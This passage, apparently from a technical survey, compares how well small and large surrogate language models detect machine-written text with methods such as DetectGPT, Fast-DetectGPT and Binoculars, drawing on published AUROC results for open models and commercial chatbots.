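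In most of these experiments, the source model continues the first 20 or 30 tokens of a human-written passage, and the detector has to distinguish the continuation from the original. The two texts therefore share a subject, and no hidden instruction makes the machine text look surprising.

### Nine pairings of three models

In the DetectGPT paper, Mitchell and colleagues tested all nine combinations of source and surrogate using GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They averaged the results over news articles (the XSum dataset), Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and Reddit stories (WritingPrompts), with 200 samples from each. DetectGPT worked best when the source scored its own text. Averaged over the three sources, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo did better as surrogates than GPT-J, the largest of the three. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that combining several surrogates might work better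 than using one.

Each surrogate's average includes its result on text it generated itself. In the paper's main experiments, GPT-J detected its own text with an average AUROC of 0.95, while GPT-2 detected its own with 0.99. GPT-J's lower average as a surrogate may therefore be partly due to its own text being harder to detect.

In *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2023) repeated the nine pairings with the same models and datasets. The "surrogate" in their title is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values at new points from a few known ones, rather than a language model. A language model scores only a few of DetectGPT's rewrites, and the Gaussian process estimates the other scores from how similar the rewrites are to one another. At each step, the language model scores the rewrite whose predicted score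 is most uncertain. The method fits a new Gaussian process to every passage and still needs a language model to supply the first scores.

In their grid, the language model scored only 15 texts per passage. Using the same model as source and scorer again gave the best results, and GPT-Neo was the best scorer on average. The Gaussian process raised the AUROC by up to 0.03 over DetectGPT with the same number of queries, but a mismatch between source and scorer still lowered it.

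### Small and large surrogates

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024) then tested a much larger grid in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, with 23 open models as surrogates and 16 models as sources. The surrogates had between 70 million and 6.7 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's GPT-2 family, Meta's OPT family, and GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, all from the research group EleutherAI. The sources were 13 open models plus GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. For each test, they mixed 300 human texts with 300 machine texts, and they averaged the results over Wikipedia passages and stories.

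Their main score is DetectGPT's perturbation discrepancy, which they call curvature. These are the AUROCs for some of the pairings:

| Source | OPT-125M as surrogate | OPT-350M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | GPT-J (6B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| OPT-350M | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
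| GPT-J | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Average over all 16 sources | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The small surrogates worked on text from every source, but the large ones worked well only on their own text and sometimes on text from closely related models. Across the 13 open sources, OPT-125M's AUROC averaged 0.06 below what the source model achieved on its own text, while OPT-6.7B's averaged 0.43 below.

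Large surrogates did worst on text from small models. When GPT-J scored text by OPT-125M, a random human text looked more machine-like than a random machine text 75% of the time. The figure was 86% for text by DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2. Reversing the threshold would raise the AUROC for DistilGPT2 from 0.14 to 0.86, but someone who doesn't know which model the text came from can't tell whether to reverse it.

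The surrogate's size mattered more than its similarity to the source model. OPT models were the best surrogates for OPT-6.7B's text, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.91, but the smallest GPT-2 still reached 0.85. GPT-J and GPT-Neo-2.7B come from the same developer and were trained on the same dataset, the Pile, yet GPT-J detected GPT-Neo-2.7B's text with an AUROC of only 0.56. GPT-Neo-2.7B detected GPT-J's text with an AUROC of 0.81.

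Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested a classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2 text. This classifier, which they call an oracle, averaged only 0.77, well below the small surrogates. After a paraphrasing model reworded Wikipedia-style passages generated by four OPT models, OPT-125M's average AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.84 and OPT-6.7B's from 0.50 to 0.40, so the small surrogate kept its advantage.

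### Why large surrogates failed

Mireshghallah and colleagues compared how OPT-125M, OPT-350M and OPT-6.7B scored human and machine text. OPT-6.7B gave human text a higher likelihood than OPT-125M did, and it gave text from smaller models a lower likelihood than human text. The researchers conclude that a small model gives high scores to a wider range of machine text than a large one does, including text from models larger than itself.

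The cross-entropy inequality gives the same result for log-likelihood. A better surrogate reduces KL(h‖q), its extra surprisal on human text. It does not reduce KL(p‖q) in the same way if the source is a weak model, because it no longer shares that model's mistakes. Suppose that at some position a person's probabilities for three tokens are (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and that a weak source overuses the third token, with probabilities of (0.40, 0.20, 0.40). The expected surprisals under two invented surrogates are:

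| Surrogate | Its probabilities | Human text | Weak source's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | (0.42, 0.20, 0.38) | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Large | (0.52, 0.30, 0.18) | 1.03 | 1.19 |

The small surrogate makes the same mistake as the source, so the machine text is slightly more predictable under it. The large surrogate's predictions are closer to the person's writing, so the human text is more predictable under that model and the ranking reverses.

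This explains the results on weak sources, but not why large surrogates were also worse at detecting GPT-4, which is far stronger than any of them. The rewriting step may be the reason. OPT-6.7B's discrepancies were higher overall than OPT-125M's, especially on human text. A large model has learned more facts, so when T5 replaces a correct name or date in a Wikipedia passage, the large model's probability may drop sharply even though a person wrote the original. A small model may assign the right and wrong names similar probabilities. If so, the large surrogate would give human passages the high discrepancy that DetectGPT treats as a sign of machine text.

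### Partly trained surrogates

EleutherAI published copies of its Pythia models from different points in training, which allowed Mireshghallah and colleagues to vary a surrogate's ability without changing its size. Average AUROCs over 15 sources were:

| Pythia model | 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 143,000 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
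| 1.4B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 410M | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 160M | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 70M | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

After 1,000 steps, all five models did about equally well. Further training made the large ones much worse and hardly changed the small ones. Large size alone therefore does not make a model a poor surrogate, since one with 2.8 billion parameters works well until it has learned to predict text well.

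The two smallest models had their lowest averages after 1,000 steps, although the authors write that the final copy was consistently the worst. The authors suggest that a partly trained model has a smoother probability function, so it "over-claims" other models' text as its own, while longer training narrows the range of text that it scores highly. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

### How far "smaller is better" holds

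The advantage of small surrogates depends partly on which sources are averaged. Seven of the 16 sources had fewer than a billion parameters, and large surrogates did worst on those. Someone checking an essay is unlikely to encounter text from a model like DistilGPT2. On the six largest sources, OPT-125M averaged 0.87 and OPT-6.7B averaged 0.73. That gap of 0.14 is still clear, but it is well under half the gap across all 16 sources.

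The advantage also depends on the score. Mireshghallah and colleagues repeated the grid with log-likelihood, which needs no rewrites. Their results for the two chatbots were:

| Surrogate | GPT-4, discrepancy | GPT-4, log-likelihood | ChatGPT, discrepancy | ChatGPT, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| OPT-125M | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
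| GPT-2, largest version | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

With log-likelihood, a surrogate's size made almost no difference on chatbot text. All 23 surrogates had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.95 on GPT-4 and between 0.90 and 0.95 on ChatGPT. Every surrogate also did at least as well with log-likelihood as the best one did with DetectGPT's discrepancy score. The paper's best-known comparison, 0.90 for OPT-125M and 0.65 for GPT-J on GPT-4 text, is therefore mostly a finding about that score.

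Large surrogates failed on text from small open models with log-likelihood too, and OPT-6.7B had an AUROC of only 0.40 on OPT-125M's text. Not all large sources were easy to detect with log-likelihood either. Every surrogate scored between 0.79 and 0.83 on GPT-3, which was not tuned as a chatbot. This fits the theory that a surrogate doesn't need to match the source closely if the source's choices are narrow enough.

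Small differences in these tables mean little. With 300 texts of each kind per dataset, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.01, so the results are too imprecise to tell whether the smallest GPT-2 is better than OPT-125M.

The figures also changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), the AUROCs on ChatGPT text were 0.81 for OPT-125M, 0.58 for OPT-6.7B and 0.45 for GPT-J. The conference version has 0.86, 0.67 and 0.62. Some older figures remain in the conference version, which gives OPT-6.7B's overall average as 0.46 in one place and 0.54 in another.

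One possible reason is that the older figures cover only Wikipedia passages, although the preprint describes them as averages over two datasets. The preprint's AUROCs for text by OPT-6.7B match those that a conference appendix gives for SQuAD, the Wikipedia dataset, alone. If this is right, GPT-J's AUROC on ChatGPT text was 0.45 for Wikipedia passages and about 0.79 for stories, so the type of text would matter about as much as the choice of surrogate. The Pythia results probably come from the older set too, because the fully trained 2.8B model's AUROC on ChatGPT text is 0.52 in those results and 0.67 in the main grid.

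### How much Fast-DetectGPT loses

A mismatch between the surrogate and the source model hurts Fast-DetectGPT much less than DetectGPT. Bao and colleagues tested both methods on news, Wikipedia passages and stories, using five open models as sources. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.9887 when the source model did both the sampling and the scoring, and 0.9677 when GPT-J did the sampling and GPT-Neo-2.7B did the scoring for every source. DetectGPT's average fell from 0.9554 to 0.8736 when GPT-Neo did the scoring. Fast-DetectGPT with surrogates therefore did better than DetectGPT with the source model.

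The averages with surrogates are slightly inflated because GPT-Neo, the surrogate, was also one of the five source models. Excluding it as a source lowers Fast-DetectGPT's average from 0.987 to 0.960 and DetectGPT's from 0.949 to 0.847. Bao and colleagues chose GPT-Neo because it worked better than GPT-2 and GPT-J in their tests, but a user who doesn't know the source model could not choose a surrogate the same way.

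The authors later added four sources that were less like GPT-Neo. Averages over the three datasets, excluding GPT-Neo's own text, were:

| Source | Fast-DetectGPT, source model | Fast-DetectGPT, surrogates | DetectGPT, source model | DetectGPT, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.852 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.839 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.935 | 0.858 |
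| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 0.975 | 0.940 | 0.894 | 0.840 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 0.994 | 0.942 | 0.975 | 0.722 |
| OPT-13B | 0.986 | 0.939 | 0.936 | 0.833 |
| Llama (13B) | 0.936 | 0.809 | 0.732 | 0.664 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.935 | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.662 |

The results were much weaker on Meta's Llama models. On news articles generated by Llama 2, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.93 with the source model to 0.70 with the surrogates. Bao and colleagues suspect that GPT-Neo's training data had little in common with Llama's. This cannot be the whole explanation, because BLOOM was trained on a separate multilingual collection and GPT-2 on a different set of web pages. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell far less on both.

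Llama text was also harder to detect without any mismatch. When Llama and Llama 2 scored their own Wikipedia-style text, log-likelihood had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50, so the models assigned about the same likelihood to human passages as to their own. When the gap is that small, even small errors in a surrogate's scores can obscure it. How much a mismatch hurts detection therefore depends on the source model as well as on how well the surrogate matches it.

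Using the source model for both sampling and scoring was not always best. On GPT-Neo's text, sampling with GPT-J and scoring with GPT-Neo gave an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.994 when GPT-Neo did both. Across three sources and three datasets, sampling with GPT-J raised the average AUROC from 0.9925 to 0.9945. These gains are tiny because there was almost no room for improvement, but they are evidence that the alternative tokens do not have to come from the source model.

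### A less favourable replication

*AdaDetectGPT* (2025), which presents a modified version of Fast-DetectGPT, reports much lower results for the original method with the same surrogates. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.82 on Wikipedia passages and 0.86 on stories, compared with the 0.97 and 0.98 that Bao and colleagues reported. A mismatch between surrogate and source model cannot explain the difference, because it also appears when GPT-Neo scores its own text. In that setting, the AUROC on Wikipedia passages was 0.92 in *AdaDetectGPT* and 0.999 in the original paper.

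Sampling settings might explain why the results of Bao and colleagues differ from those in *AdaDetectGPT*. In the experiments by Bao and colleagues, log-likelihood detected GPT-2's text with an AUROC of 0.91 when GPT-2 did the scoring. The results of Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this figure would have been below 0.5 if GPT-2 had sampled without restrictions. The default top-k limit of 50 that Kempton and colleagues warned about would account for the higher figure. Bao and colleagues also obtained similar results with the default settings and an explicit limit of 40, with AUROCs of 0.968 and 0.977 respectively for Fast-DetectGPT with surrogates. If the *AdaDetectGPT* experiments ran without a limit, their text would have been harder to detect. If this conjecture is right, the best-known figures describe text from a somewhat restricted sampler.

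With stronger restrictions on sampling, detection was almost as accurate with a surrogate as with the source model. At a temperature of 0.8, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.9995 with the source model and 0.9987 with the surrogates, while DetectGPT's was 0.965 and 0.942. GPT-Neo evidently gave high probability to most of the tokens that the source models favoured.

### Grids with newer models

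Many recent papers use a single surrogate for all sources instead of testing each surrogate with each source. *SpecDetect* (2025), for example, uses GPT-J for 12 open and closed sources. This setup can compare detection methods, but their ranking may depend on the surrogate.

*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) compares GPT-J, Google's Gemma-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B as surrogates on Reddit text. GPT-J gave the best results across detection methods. This fits the older finding that a less capable surrogate can work better, since GPT-J dates from 2021 and is much weaker than the other two as a language model. The paper instead attributes the result to GPT-J being a stronger model that estimates probabilities more reliably.

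Fast-DetectGPT's results with Gemma-7B, a newer surrogate, also follow the earlier pattern. Its AUROC was higher on text from newer models, rising from 0.77 on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo to 0.87 on Llama and OPT-13B and 0.99 on Llama-3-8B.

There is also evidence against small surrogates. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) tested three surrogates on text by GPT-5-chat, a closed model. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROCs were:

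| Surrogate | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one, but the DeepSeek model did far worse than either. The DeepSeek model has as many parameters as the smaller Qwen and was trained to imitate a reasoning model. Training after pretraining can therefore matter more than doubling a model's size.

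Tuning a surrogate to follow instructions usually helps. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) compared the original and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, and five of six existing detection methods worked better with the tuned versions. *RepreGuard* (2025), which tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities, also found that tuned surrogates were generally better, though the untuned Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. All the models with 7 billion or more parameters worked well in that test, as did some smaller ones. Because the detector does not use token probabilities, these results provide little evidence about whether a large model's probabilities are a good basis for detection.

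Small surrogates did better when the score was the perturbation discrepancy or the sources included weak models, so these results do not support a general rule about surrogate size. Neither condition applies to Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-5-chat.

### Sources tuned for conversation

The sources in the older grids had mostly learned only to continue text, whereas chatbots go through heavy further training. Miao and colleagues provide a useful comparison between Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chatbot from the Llama family. Each model scored its own text with DetectGPT, using 200 queries per passage:

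| Source and scorer | News | Wikipedia passages | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

DetectGPT performed near chance on most of the Llama 2 text, even with the source model's probabilities, but worked well on most of the Vicuna text. If this pattern is general, grids of untuned models make chatbot text look harder to detect than it is. However, each text was scored with the model that generated it, so the comparison does not show whether an untuned surrogate would assign high probability to Vicuna's text.

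Tuning could also make a surrogate less useful by shifting the source model towards wording that the surrogate rates as unlikely. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* reports that Fast-DetectGPT, with Gemma-7B as the surrogate, had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.99 on text from the 11 open models but only 0.48 on text from GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the white-box test on GPT-4 Turbo, so outside researchers can't tell whether the low score comes from a mismatch between the two models or from text that is hard to detect even with GPT-4 Turbo's own probabilities.

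Open models with chatbot-style training can separate those two explanations. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses five tuned source models with 7 to 119 billion parameters: two OLMo models, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 4. The default surrogates in its black-box tests are small Qwen3.5 models, but it also tries larger ones and several from other families, including the older Falcon-7B, so the pairings include both close and distant models. The white-box tests exclude Mistral Small 4 because some two-model detectors also need an untuned version from the same line, and none has been published.

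## Tests on text from commercial chatbots

Researchers who test a surrogate on a closed chatbot's text have no white-box result for comparison, so they can measure only how well the surrogate's scores separate that text from human writing.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

Guo, Zhang and colleagues published HC3, the collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, with *How Close Is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* in 2023. Its ChatGPT answers are easy to detect. Baidya and colleagues achieved an AUROC of 0.91 using perplexity under the smallest GPT-2. The human and ChatGPT answers are not matched for length or tone, which may have made detection easier.

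Bao and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly when they tested Fast-DetectGPT later that year. They told ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4 to act as professional writers and gave them the first 30 tokens of a human-written news article or story to continue. For a third dataset, PubMedQA, the chatbots answered biomedical research questions. Each chatbot produced 150 texts per dataset at a temperature of 0.8. GPT-Neo-2.7B scored the texts, and GPT-J supplied the alternative tokens for Fast-DetectGPT. The last column of this table gives the AUROCs that *DetectZoo* reports for a 2026 re-run of Fast-DetectGPT:

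| Source and text | Likelihood | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT, 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, news | 0.958 | 0.842 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| ChatGPT, stories | 0.974 | 0.881 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| ChatGPT, biomedical answers | 0.878 | 0.744 | 0.902 | 0.783 |
| ChatGPT, average | 0.936 | 0.822 | 0.962 | 0.922 |
| GPT-4, news | 0.798 | 0.566 | 0.907 | 0.905 |
| GPT-4, stories | 0.855 | 0.622 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
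| GPT-4, biomedical answers | 0.810 | 0.681 | 0.850 | 0.690 |
| GPT-4, average | 0.821 | 0.623 | 0.906 | 0.852 |

Every method had more trouble detecting text from GPT-4 than from ChatGPT, and DetectGPT's performance dropped the most. DetectGPT does better than plain likelihood on open models, but plain likelihood beat it on both chatbots, which agrees with the chatbot results of Mireshghallah and colleagues.

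ChatGPT was also easier to detect than the older GPT-3, on which Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.870 and likelihood 0.749. Bao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning and training on human feedback push a model towards high-probability tokens. The prompts also differed, with GPT-3 continuing the opening without instructions.

The re-run's results on news and stories are so close to the original's that it probably used the same texts and surrogates. On the biomedical answers, its AUROCs are 0.12 and 0.16 lower. One possible cause is a difference in whether the software scores the question together with the answer. This would have a large effect on short answers, and Zeng and colleagues, who used much the same procedure for DALD, asked for only about 50 words.

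Zeng and colleagues also found biomedical text the hardest to detect, and suggest this is because the surrogate had seen little medical writing in training. That is doubtful for GPT-Neo, because its training set, the Pile, includes biomedical abstracts and papers. Training on such writing could equally make detection harder, because the human answers would be more predictable to the surrogate and their scores would be closer to those of the chatbot's answers.

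Bao and colleagues report recall at a fixed false positive rate only for the stories. Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1% and 98% at 10%. It caught 89% of GPT-4's stories at the 10% rate. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for ChatGPT, 80% at the 1% rate, but does not specify which texts were tested. If the human side had 150 stories, a 1% rate corresponds to one or two of them, so recall at that rate depends on how those few stories scored.

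When the researchers cut the stories to different lengths, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose steadily with length for both chatbots. DetectGPT's AUROC on GPT-4 rose up to 90 words, then fell for longer passages.

### A surrogate tuned for conversation

Miao and colleagues scored ChatGPT text with two 13-billion-parameter surrogates, Llama 2 and Vicuna, allowing 15 queries per passage. They ran DetectGPT with and without their Gaussian process.

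| Method and surrogate | News | Wikipedia passages | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT, Llama 2 | 0.397 | 0.473 | 0.641 |
| DetectGPT, Vicuna | 0.595 | 0.606 | 0.733 |
| With Gaussian process, Llama 2 | 0.631 | 0.660 | 0.742 |
| With Gaussian process, Vicuna | 0.780 | 0.714 | 0.850 |

With Llama 2 as the surrogate, DetectGPT ranked human news articles and Wikipedia passages as more machine-like than those ChatGPT wrote. Vicuna did better in every comparison. It is the same size as Llama 2 and from the same family, so the difference comes mainly from its further training. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so the gain could come from tuning for conversation in general or from learning patterns specific to ChatGPT's text.

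DetectGPT did even better with GPT-Neo, a much smaller and older model, reaching 0.842 on ChatGPT's news articles in the test by Bao and colleagues. Part of that gap may be due to the number of rewrites, because DetectGPT normally uses about 100 and Miao and colleagues allowed far fewer. The gap also fits Mireshghallah and colleagues' finding that large surrogates do badly with DetectGPT's score.

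### Binoculars and the 0.01% false positive rate

Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars, using Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, catches more than 90% of ChatGPT texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) repeats both figures and lists stories, news and student essays among the texts tested, but calls the detection rate an accuracy. Accuracy also counts the human texts that a detector correctly passes. On equal numbers of human and machine texts, a detector that caught only 80% of the machine texts and flagged no human ones would be 90% accurate.

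A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% wrongly flags one human text in 10,000. In a test with 1,000 human texts, it would usually flag none, and a detector with a rate of 0.05% would also flag none more often than not. The result is good evidence that false positives were rare on this material, but establishing a figure as exact as 0.01% would take far more human texts, and the rate may differ for other kinds of writing.

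### One surrogate, successive releases

OpenAI releases successive models under the same chatbot name and labels them by date, so GPT-3.5-0301 is from March 2023 and GPT-3.5-1106 is from November. Zeng and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT on successive releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using GPT-Neo-2.7B as the surrogate throughout. Accuracy varied erratically but mostly fell, and it dropped especially sharply on GPT-3.5-1106. Because the surrogate had not changed, a user who had checked the detector on the March release would have had no warning of that drop.

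The decline is not a steady effect of newer models. Zeng and colleagues also tested Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, and compared it with the GPT-4 release of June 2023. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROCs were:

| Text | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.914 | 0.983 |
| Stories | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| Biomedical answers | 0.818 | 0.890 |

Claude 3 was the later model and was easier to detect on two of the three datasets.

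Newer surrogates did not improve detection either. On Claude 3's news articles, Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.983 with GPT-Neo, 0.939 with Llama-3-8B and 0.913 with Llama-2-7B. GPT-Neo was also the best of the three on stories and, narrowly, on biomedical answers. The choice of surrogate mattered most on GPT-4's news articles, where Llama-2-7B reached 0.707 and GPT-Neo 0.914. The GPT-Neo runs also used GPT-J as a separate sampling model, so the scoring model may not explain the whole difference.

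### RAID and EvoBench

RAID and EvoBench are public benchmarks that cover many models and kinds of writing. Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, used them to compare existing detectors with a new one, mainly with Qwen3-8B as the surrogate. They limited RAID to seven instruction-tuned models and eight kinds of text. From EvoBench they took six model families and left out the news articles. The averages include some open models. Recall is at a 5% false positive rate:

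| Method | RAID, AUROC | RAID, recall | EvoBench, AUROC | EvoBench, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.781 | 8% | 0.820 | 49% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.670 | 25% | 0.736 | 30% |
| Binoculars | 0.719 | 37% | 0.732 | 33% |

On RAID, likelihood had the highest AUROC of the three and by far the lowest recall. At this 5% false positive rate, it caught 8% of the machine texts, while random flagging would catch 5%. It caught only 4% of the machine-written poems, slightly below chance. As in the earlier example with five formulaic texts, some of the human texts must have been extremely predictable to the surrogate. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which adjust for context, ranked the texts less accurately overall but scored more of the machine texts above the most machine-like human ones.

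The adjustment removes misleading differences between contexts, but it can also lower the AUROC by removing real ones when chatbots tend to write in predictable contexts. On EvoBench's stories, likelihood reached 0.974 and Fast-DetectGPT only 0.807. The entropy of the surrogate's predictions reached 0.967 by itself, presumably with low entropy taken as the sign of a machine. If so, the next word was generally more predictable to Qwen3-8B in the machine-written stories, and Fast-DetectGPT subtracts out that difference. Suppose human stories average 3.0 nats of both surprisal and entropy, while a chatbot's average 2.3 nats of surprisal and 2.4 of entropy. The surprisals differ by 0.7, but entropy minus surprisal is 0 for the human stories and 0.1 for the chatbot's, so most of the signal is gone.

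Zeng and colleagues got much higher scores from Fast-DetectGPT on part of RAID. With 1,000 human texts and 1,000 GPT-4 texts for each of six kinds of writing, its AUROC ranged from 0.855 for poetry to 0.913 for Reddit posts. The AUROC for recipes was 0.912, whereas Jiang and colleagues report 0.496. The two tests used different surrogates and different models to generate the text, so Fast-DetectGPT has no single score on RAID.

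### Altered text in DetectRL

DetectRL is a harder benchmark because it mixes ordinary chatbot output with altered text. Some of its samples come from prompts meant to avoid detection, and others went through paraphrasing or small edits afterwards. The version that Wong and colleagues used has 4,016 human and 4,016 machine texts, drawn from paper abstracts, news, stories and Yelp reviews. They report these AUROCs for unaltered surrogates:

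| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | PaLM 2 | Llama-2-70B | Claude Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.629 | 0.700 | 0.757 | 0.433 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.656 | 0.660 | 0.768 | 0.300 |
| Binoculars | 0.881 | 0.933 | 0.966 | 0.552 |

All three methods did worst on Claude Instant, a small early Claude model, and two of them ranked its text as more human than human text. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) reports very similar results for likelihood on paragraphs from the same four families: 0.42 for Claude, 0.67 for ChatGPT, 0.71 for PaLM and 0.79 for Llama 2. The result for Claude is therefore unlikely to be an error in one set of experiments.

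The cause of the poor results on Claude Instant is less clear. DetectRL's alterations cannot fully explain them, because DetectRL alters text from the other three sources in the same ways and Binoculars still reached an AUROC of 0.88 or more on that text. A general mismatch between Claude models and these surrogates does not explain them either, since Fast-DetectGPT did well on Claude 3. Something about Claude Instant, or about its response to DetectRL's prompts, led the surrogates to assign its wording low probability. Claude Instant may be a real example of the invented Chatbot B, which often produces tokens the surrogate rates as unlikely, but the AUROCs cannot separate that effect from the effect of the alterations.

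AUROC also varied with the type of writing. Averaged over sources, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.742 on stories and 0.770 on reviews, but 0.392 on news and 0.437 on abstracts. Binoculars ranged from 0.774 on news to 0.944 on stories.

Wong and colleagues then moved each detector from one source to another. For an unaltered detector, only the threshold carries over. They measured performance by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are machine-written) and runs from 0 to 1. Fast-DetectGPT scored at most 0.012 when moved from Claude's text to that of the other three models, presumably because the threshold was so strict that the detector flagged almost nothing. Binoculars scored 0.82 to 0.91 in the same direction, but only 0.30 to 0.40 when moved from another model's text to Claude's.

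### Eight closed models in Mix8

Mix8 contains no deliberate alterations, and all its machine text comes from closed models. Wong and colleagues assembled it from two earlier test sets, with 900 human and 3,600 machine texts in total, or 150 for each model and type of writing. Likelihood and DetectGPT used GPT-Neo for scoring, Fast-DetectGPT used GPT-J and GPT-Neo, and Binoculars used its usual Falcon pair. The AUROCs were:

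| Source | Likelihood | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.907 | 0.783 | 0.949 | 0.994 |
| GPT-4 | 0.769 | 0.614 | 0.900 | 0.981 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.866 | 0.797 | 0.926 | 0.981 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.903 | 0.778 | 0.947 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.807 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.676 | 0.455 | 0.854 | 0.966 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.762 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.971 |
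| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.839 | 0.594 | 0.955 | 0.990 |
| Average | 0.808 | 0.663 | 0.893 | 0.974 |

Wong and colleagues' results are the best evidence that an unaltered surrogate can distinguish the text of many closed chatbots from human writing. They tested Binoculars on eight models without adjusting its two Falcon models to any of them. Although Falcon dates from 2023, Binoculars scored 0.971 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.990 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from 2025.

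Likelihood with GPT-Neo was much less reliable, with its score falling from 0.907 on GPT-3.5 to 0.676 on GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the decline may come from the type of text, since the last three models in the table wrote paper abstracts while the first five wrote biomedical answers. Release date alone explains little, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was easier to detect than Gemini 1.5 Pro with three of the four methods.

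An example from Wong and colleagues shows how likelihood can fail to distinguish human from machine text. The question is whether health care benefits in Kenya are distributed according to the principles of universal coverage. Under unaltered Falcon-7B, the human answer is slightly more predictable, with an average log-likelihood of −2.660 compared with −2.705 for GPT-4's answer. The human answer begins by repeating the question's phrase about the principles of universal coverage, which a language model predicts easily. GPT-4's answer begins with "No" and then lists obstacles. In a passage of this length, the way an answer opens can affect its average likelihood more than whether a person or a machine wrote it.

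Binoculars' lead over Fast-DetectGPT in Mix8 probably comes more from its surrogate models than from its formula. *AdaDetectGPT* compares the two methods on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their AUROCs differ by at most about 0.003 in each of the eight combinations of chatbot and dataset. In that comparison, Fast-DetectGPT used Google's Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, and the close scores suggest that Binoculars used the same pair. If so, Fast-DetectGPT's subtraction and Binoculars' division rank texts in nearly the same order, and the large gap in Mix8 arises because Binoculars used the Falcon pair while Fast-DetectGPT used the older GPT-J and GPT-Neo.

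### Newer chatbots

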